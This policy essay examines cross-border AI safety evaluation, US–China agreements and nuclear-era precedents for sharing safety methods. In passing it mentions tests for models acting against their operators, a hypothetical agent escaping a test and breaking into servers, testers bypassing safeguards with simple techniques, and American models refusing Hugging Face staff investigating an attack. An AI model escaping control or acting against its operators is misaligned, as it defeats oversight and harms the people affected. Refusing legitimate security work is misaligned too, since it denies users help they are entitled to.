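American chip controls already leave Chinese labs with less computing power for long tests. The June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 extended this approach to the models themselves. It kept foreigners from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). In July, Beijing was discussing restrictions of its own, including licences for advanced models, possibly open-weight ones too, and making it a national security offence to leak model technology. China had new AI export controls by the end of October, though AI Safety in China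 described them as "not the end of open weight".

It's hard to know how much the talk of Chinese restrictions has to do with safety. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* could not tell whether it reflected worry about uncontrollable models or about know-how leaking abroad. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping's July speech supported open source in one of its four points and called for AI to be secure and controllable in the next. Chinese leaders have long insisted on development and security together, and Webster thinks they have not decided how to balance the two for open models.

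Washington has also considered acting against Chinese models directly. Axios reported that in August the Trump administration appeared to be looking for ways to regulate open-source models as they caught up with closed ones. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the White House was also drafting plans to make other countries choose between American and Chinese AI. If many countries did choose, each developer would answer to the regulators and customers on its own side, much as Soviet aircraft designers once did.

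Restrictions can also discourage the contacts through which methods spread. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The academy belongs to the network that China presents as its counterpart to the British and American AI institutes. American researchers may still talk to its staff, but AI Frontiers notes that the limits on what they can discuss are unclear for a technical subject like AI, and a cautious university lawyer might well advise against talking at all.

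Rivalry might still make some practices more alike. If Beijing comes to regard its best models as strategic assets, Chinese labs may keep the weights to themselves and vet their customers, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. That would remove the biggest difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5. It would also make Chinese safeguards harder to check. Because GLM-5.3's weights were public, CAISI and Anthropic could assess the model without Z.ai's permission. CAISI published its assessment within three weeks of the weights' release, and Anthropic published its own less than two weeks later.

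## What do these differences mean for agreements between countries?

If Chinese developers stop publishing the weights of their best models, foreign governments will depend much more on what Chinese testers tell them. Chinese officials already depend on what American testers tell them about the restricted American models. There are several ways for governments to agree on how to treat each other's test results without first agreeing on how to test.

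### Four kinds of agreement

Under a common rulebook, developers everywhere would run the same tests and hold back a model at the same scores. Each government would have to trust the others to enforce the rules at home, and would probably want inspectors to check. Aviation has only partly achieved a common rulebook after decades of work, and American and European regulators still interpret identical sentences differently. An AI rulebook would also go out of date quickly. The score of Z.ai's model on one test of writing attacks more than doubled from one version to the next.

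Governments could instead share a goal and choose their own methods. They might all promise, for example, that no developer will release a model that gives a novice serious help with a biological weapon. This suits countries with different regulatory styles, but each government can declare its own methods good enough. The promises developers made at Seoul had this form, and several companies broke them without penalty.

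Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results in place of its own, which saves developers time and money. The accepting country needs confidence in the foreign tester's skill and independence, and it inherits any mistakes, as countries that relied on the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX found.

In the least demanding agreement, governments only define what counts as an AI incident, decide how serious one must be to report, and promise to report such incidents to each other. Graylin and colleagues describe a proposal like this from a session at the July conference in Shanghai, which took the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as its precedent. The American and Soviet governments expected to remain adversaries when they signed that agreement, which set rules for their navies' ships and aircraft operating close to each other but did not limit the size of either fleet.

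| Agreement | What each side must trust | How to check | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rulebook | That others enforce the rules | Inspections, repeated tests | Different readings; outdated tests |
| Shared goals, national methods | That others' methods are adequate | Reading each other's reasoning | Everyone claims success |
| Mutual recognition | The foreign tester's skill and independence | Audits, repeating a sample of tests | One tester's mistake spreads |
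| Vocabulary and incident reports | That others will speak up | Comparing reports with outside evidence | Silence, or late and vague reports |

The Shanghai proposal also included shared test suites and mutual recognition to enforce the rest. Several people at the conference told Graylin, without prompting, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the IAEA's work, but they doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Their doubt makes the modest options look more realistic for now, though even an incident report is hard to use if the two sides test so differently that neither can interpret the other's findings.

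### A British evaluator reads a Chinese report

Suppose that Britain's AI Security Institute receives a Shanghai laboratory's report on a new Chinese model and has to advise ministers on how dangerous the model is. The laboratory tested whether the model refuses forbidden content, whether it can break into a practice network, how well it answers multiple-choice questions in biology, and how easily prompts can bypass its safeguards. The laboratory concluded that the risk was "controllable". The developer has kept the weights private but has given the institute two weeks of online access. The gaps in this hypothetical report resemble those in published Chinese testing. The four kinds of divergence that the IAEA devised for reactor reviews show how much of the report the institute can use.

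The first difficulty is scope. The report doesn't cover whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory work, or whether it would act against its operators. The IAEA advises regulators to fill such gaps themselves or look for a third regulator's review, so the institute might ask its American counterpart, CAISI, whether it has tested the model. The report also contains pages on politically sensitive questions, which Britain has no need to test and the institute can read as background. A lack of detail matters less than a missing topic, since the institute can ask for the test logs and examine one or two areas closely.

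The laboratory arranged its findings under the headings of a Chinese standard. This is not a serious obstacle, because British law does not require fixed chapters. An evaluator that cares mainly about substance needs only a table showing where each finding appears, and in nuclear licensing the applicant often has to prepare one.

A test suite, including its tasks, software and scoring rules, is the closest thing AI has to an engineering code. If the laboratory ran its cyber tests on Inspect, the free British tool, the institute can open the logs and rescore them. If the laboratory used its own suite, someone has to work out how a score of 60% compares with scores on the British tests, which could take longer than running new tests.

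The two sides may also expect different things of a test. Say the laboratory let the model attempt the network attack three times and it failed each time. When British and American testers gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at a simulated attack, it succeeded once. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail three times in a row about 73% of the time:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

The sentence "the model did not complete the attack" would then be true but badly misleading. Even ten failures in a row would rule out only success rates above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

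| Part of the report | What the institute can use | What it must do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of ordinary harmful requests | Most results in Chinese | A sample of them, and tests in English |
| Political content | Background only | Nothing |
| Breaking into networks | Logs and successful attacks | More attempts at tasks the model failed |
| Biology questions | Evidence of general knowledge | Tests with experts on dangerous tasks |
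| Resistance to manipulation | Attacks that worked | New attacks by its own testers |
| Loss of control | Nothing | All of it |
| Verdict of "controllable" | The reasoning | Its own judgement |

Successful attacks are more useful than failed ones because they prove that the model has an ability, whichever country's testers found it. A failed attack may only mean that the testers gave up early.

The institute would also want to know whether the laboratory reported its results honestly. If the report contains 200 results and 20 of them are false, repeating 20 chosen at random gives the institute about an 89% chance of picking at least one false result. It would have to allow for chance differences between the original and repeated results, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Repeating the reported tests would not reveal whether the laboratory had left out its most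 worrying findings, because every number in the report could still be correct.

It therefore matters who wrote the report. In the same collection from Shanghai, Triolo describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory as technically capable, but also a model developer, a government-backed institute and a commercial operation. He found little public evidence that it can demand access to other companies' models before release. Without that power, a laboratory may be able to test only what a developer chooses to show it.

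The institute would save a lot of work on ordinary refusals, some on cyberattacks, and very little on the dangers that worry it most. A Chinese evaluator with a British report, by contrast, could learn a lot about cyberattacks but would still have to do nearly all the content testing that Chinese rules require.

### How rivals have shared safety methods before

Countries have sometimes gone beyond swapping reports and helped an adversary make its technology safer. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States shared methods for preventing nuclear accidents and theft with some rivals and withheld them from others. He compares American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan.

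One of the technologies was the permissive action link, an electronic lock that stops anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States began fitting the locks in the early 1960s and wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech. Soviet engineers could work out the rest, so the Americans did not have to hand over a design.

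Later versions of the locks were harder to share because designers had built them deep into the weapon, and explaining how they worked could reveal how American warheads were made. When China showed interest in the 1990s, the United States refused. After 2001, Pakistan worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling its weapons.

Ding's explanation depends on how complex the technology is and how much the two countries' technical experts trust each other. A country can share a simple idea in a speech, but a complex system depends on know-how that engineers pick up by working together and rarely share with strangers. American and Russian weapons scientists had this kind of trust in the 1990s, which helped them work together to guard Russian plutonium and uranium.

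American and Chinese scientists had fewer. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that both sides were keen when scientific contacts opened in the early 1970s, because China wanted to learn and the United States wanted to resume work that the 1949 revolution had interrupted. The weapons laboratories began contacts much later, and accusations of Chinese espionage ended them in the late 1990s. In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing, but rivalry has since derailed official work on the subject, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. Experts still meet there unofficially, most recently in July 2026.

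AI safety methods range from simple to complex in much the same way. Staged release is a simple idea, and Z.ai could adopt it after reading about Anthropic's scheme. Training a model to resist manipulation is much more like a modern weapon lock, because the method depends on how the developer trains the whole model. A technique that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably also makes the agent more useful to an army.

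RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation, which could leak information, and concentrate on risk management and incident reporting. It also notes that earlier contact between experts made cooperation on weapon locks easier. These two points conflict, because engineers who discuss only reporting forms may never build the trust they would need in an emergency. They could work together on tools that are already public, such as Inspect, without giving away much, and anyone who suspects a hidden switch can read the code.

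Weapon locks are a hopeful precedent, but one of their advantages may not carry over to AI. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to stop a rogue officer from launching a missile, so the Americans didn't need to check that it used the locks. An AI developer that receives a good safety method may still skip it to save time or to keep customers who dislike refusals.

Nuclear power stations offer a second precedent, this time between companies. After Chernobyl, operators from both sides of the Cold War set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which held its founding meeting in Moscow in May 1989. Almost every company that runs a commercial nuclear station now belongs to it. Teams of engineers from other companies visit a station, watch people work and suggest changes to the managers. WANO also circulates reports of accidents and near misses. It keeps its reviews confidential,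 which makes managers more willing to be frank, and it can't fine or close a station.

Operators accept this because an accident at one station can turn the public against all of them. But the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi was a member, and membership did not lead it to build a higher sea wall. WANO's reviews had focused on how people operated a station rather than on whether its design could survive a large tsunami. After 2011 the association widened the reviews and made them more frequent.

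Like nuclear operators, AI developers fear a public backlash. But they compete directly with each other, which French and Soviet power stations did not, and an Anthropic engineer visiting Z.ai would learn things worth a great deal of money. An AI equivalent of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) might therefore have to start with incident reports and limit visits to how a company contains its agents or protects its weights.

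### What exists by December 2026

Five arrangements now deal with parts of the problem, and none lets one country rely on another's safety tests.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Who is absent |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Risks and benefits of advanced AI, incident alerts | Every other country |
| Network of evaluation institutes | Methods for testing models | China |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, Shanghai | Training, infrastructure, help for poorer countries | The United States and all major Western democracies |
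| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Evidence, and broad debate among 193 countries | No country formally; the United States sent working-level officials |
| Paris Call | Outside testing, alerts about serious incidents | The United States, China, Google, Meta |

The US–China dialogue matters most for frontier models, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that it began with a promise to talk, made during President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that the two sides would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). That was a sensible place to start, because Graylin found that Chinese regulators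 were unlikely to respond to proposals about loss of control but might cooperate against criminals and terrorists.

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) noted that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House did not define an incident. American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. It is unclear whether an agent that escapes from a test and breaks into one company's servers would qualify.

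The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but *Urgent* (2026), a report on the same deal by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, called it "artificial intelligence" throughout. This probably reflects Trump's taste more than any dispute about risk. But if the two sides describe the subject of their agreement differently, they will need to define an incident in writing before one happens.

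Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This was the closest either government had come to discussing safety practices. At Shenzhen, however, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that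 neither side had explained how it would work. The agreement also doesn't cover how companies test chatbots.

The network of evaluation institutes is more technical. It grew out of the 2024 Seoul summit, and its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In joint exercises, institutes have tested the same models and compared their methods, which mutual recognition would need as groundwork. In December 2025 members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The network's biggest weakness is China's absence, because British and American testers already examine Chinese models but have no regular way to compare methods with the people who tested them first.

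China has meanwhile set up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July, reportedly including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. At a conference that opened the next day, Xi offered 5,000 training places over five years to people from developing countries. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of policy experts at which some speakers dismissed the organisation as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. Graylin thinks China does intend it to compete with Western and UN institutions, but that its actual programme is close to what the UN wants for poorer countries. He would rather Western governments sent observers than stayed away. The organisation has no evident role so far in testing frontier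 models.

The UN process includes every member country, which limits how much it can settle. All 193 members could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. In the consultations beforehand, governments' top priority was building their own AI capacity, whereas most other groups put safety first. A 40-member scientific panel presented its first report, and its chairs left out policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. The panel has a three-year term, but the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The American position leaves little room for the process to go further. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

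The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, is unusual in joining governments and companies. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. As is usual with agreements on shared goals, signatories can easily avoid acting, since a company that skips outside testing can say it wasn't appropriate.

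Incident reporting appears in several of these efforts, so it may be where practice converges first. But the definitions of an incident already differ. California's law covers four categories, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has its own classification, and the US–China channel has no definition yet. According to Tanner and colleagues, New York and California have worked together on a definition because incompatible reports would be hard to compare. The United States and China will certainly need to coordinate for the same reason.

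### Should countries keep some differences?

Identical tests everywhere would make reports easier to share but would also make everyone overlook the same things. If two institutes each miss a dangerous flaw 20% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if they use the same tasks, software and scoring rules, both could miss it nearly 20% of the time, and the second institute's testing would add almost nothing.

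For example, a government that had seen only Mistral's results for GLM-5.3 would have thought the model's safeguards fairly strong, but Anthropic often got round them with simple techniques. Developers can also train a model to do well on a test they know is coming, but this is harder if several countries keep their own tests private.

Each additional check adds less than the one before. Three nuclear regulators found the same weakness in the EPR's control systems, so the third review probably increased confidence in that finding without revealing anything new about it. The cost of each check doesn't fall in the same way, especially for a small developer that has to answer every regulator. Countries could reasonably compromise by sharing definitions, log formats and routine test results, while keeping separate teams and methods for the worst dangers.

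Countries also differ in what they let companies release. In Geneva, the EU's representative warned of a race to the bottom, in which countries loosen their rules to attract business. Developers seem unlikely to move far to find looser rules. They need chips, engineers and customers, and the European rules apply to anyone who sells a large model in Europe, wherever its engineers work. Moonshot allegedly got its computing power from Southeast Asia, but for better chips rather than looser safety rules.

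Users can switch to a model from another country in minutes. Some firms already turn to Chinese models where American ones are less accessible or affordable, according to Tanner and colleagues. Users often have good reasons to switch, as the staff of Hugging Face did when American models refused to help them investigate an attack. Criminals can switch too, and they need only one capable model with weak safeguards. If nine countries restrict such models and a tenth lets a developer publish the weights of one, people in all ten are exposed to its misuse.

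Governments therefore have more to gain from a common minimum standard for releasing dangerous models than from a common set of tests. They might agree that no developer will publish the weights of a model above a certain level of hacking ability until defenders have had access to it for several months. Such a rule would be easier to police than most, because a developer can't publish weights in secret. But no one could recall the copies after a violation, so the agreement would depend on deterring the first violation. The rule would also be most restrictive for China and France, whose developers have built their business on open weights, and they would reasonably ask what American companies were giving up in return.
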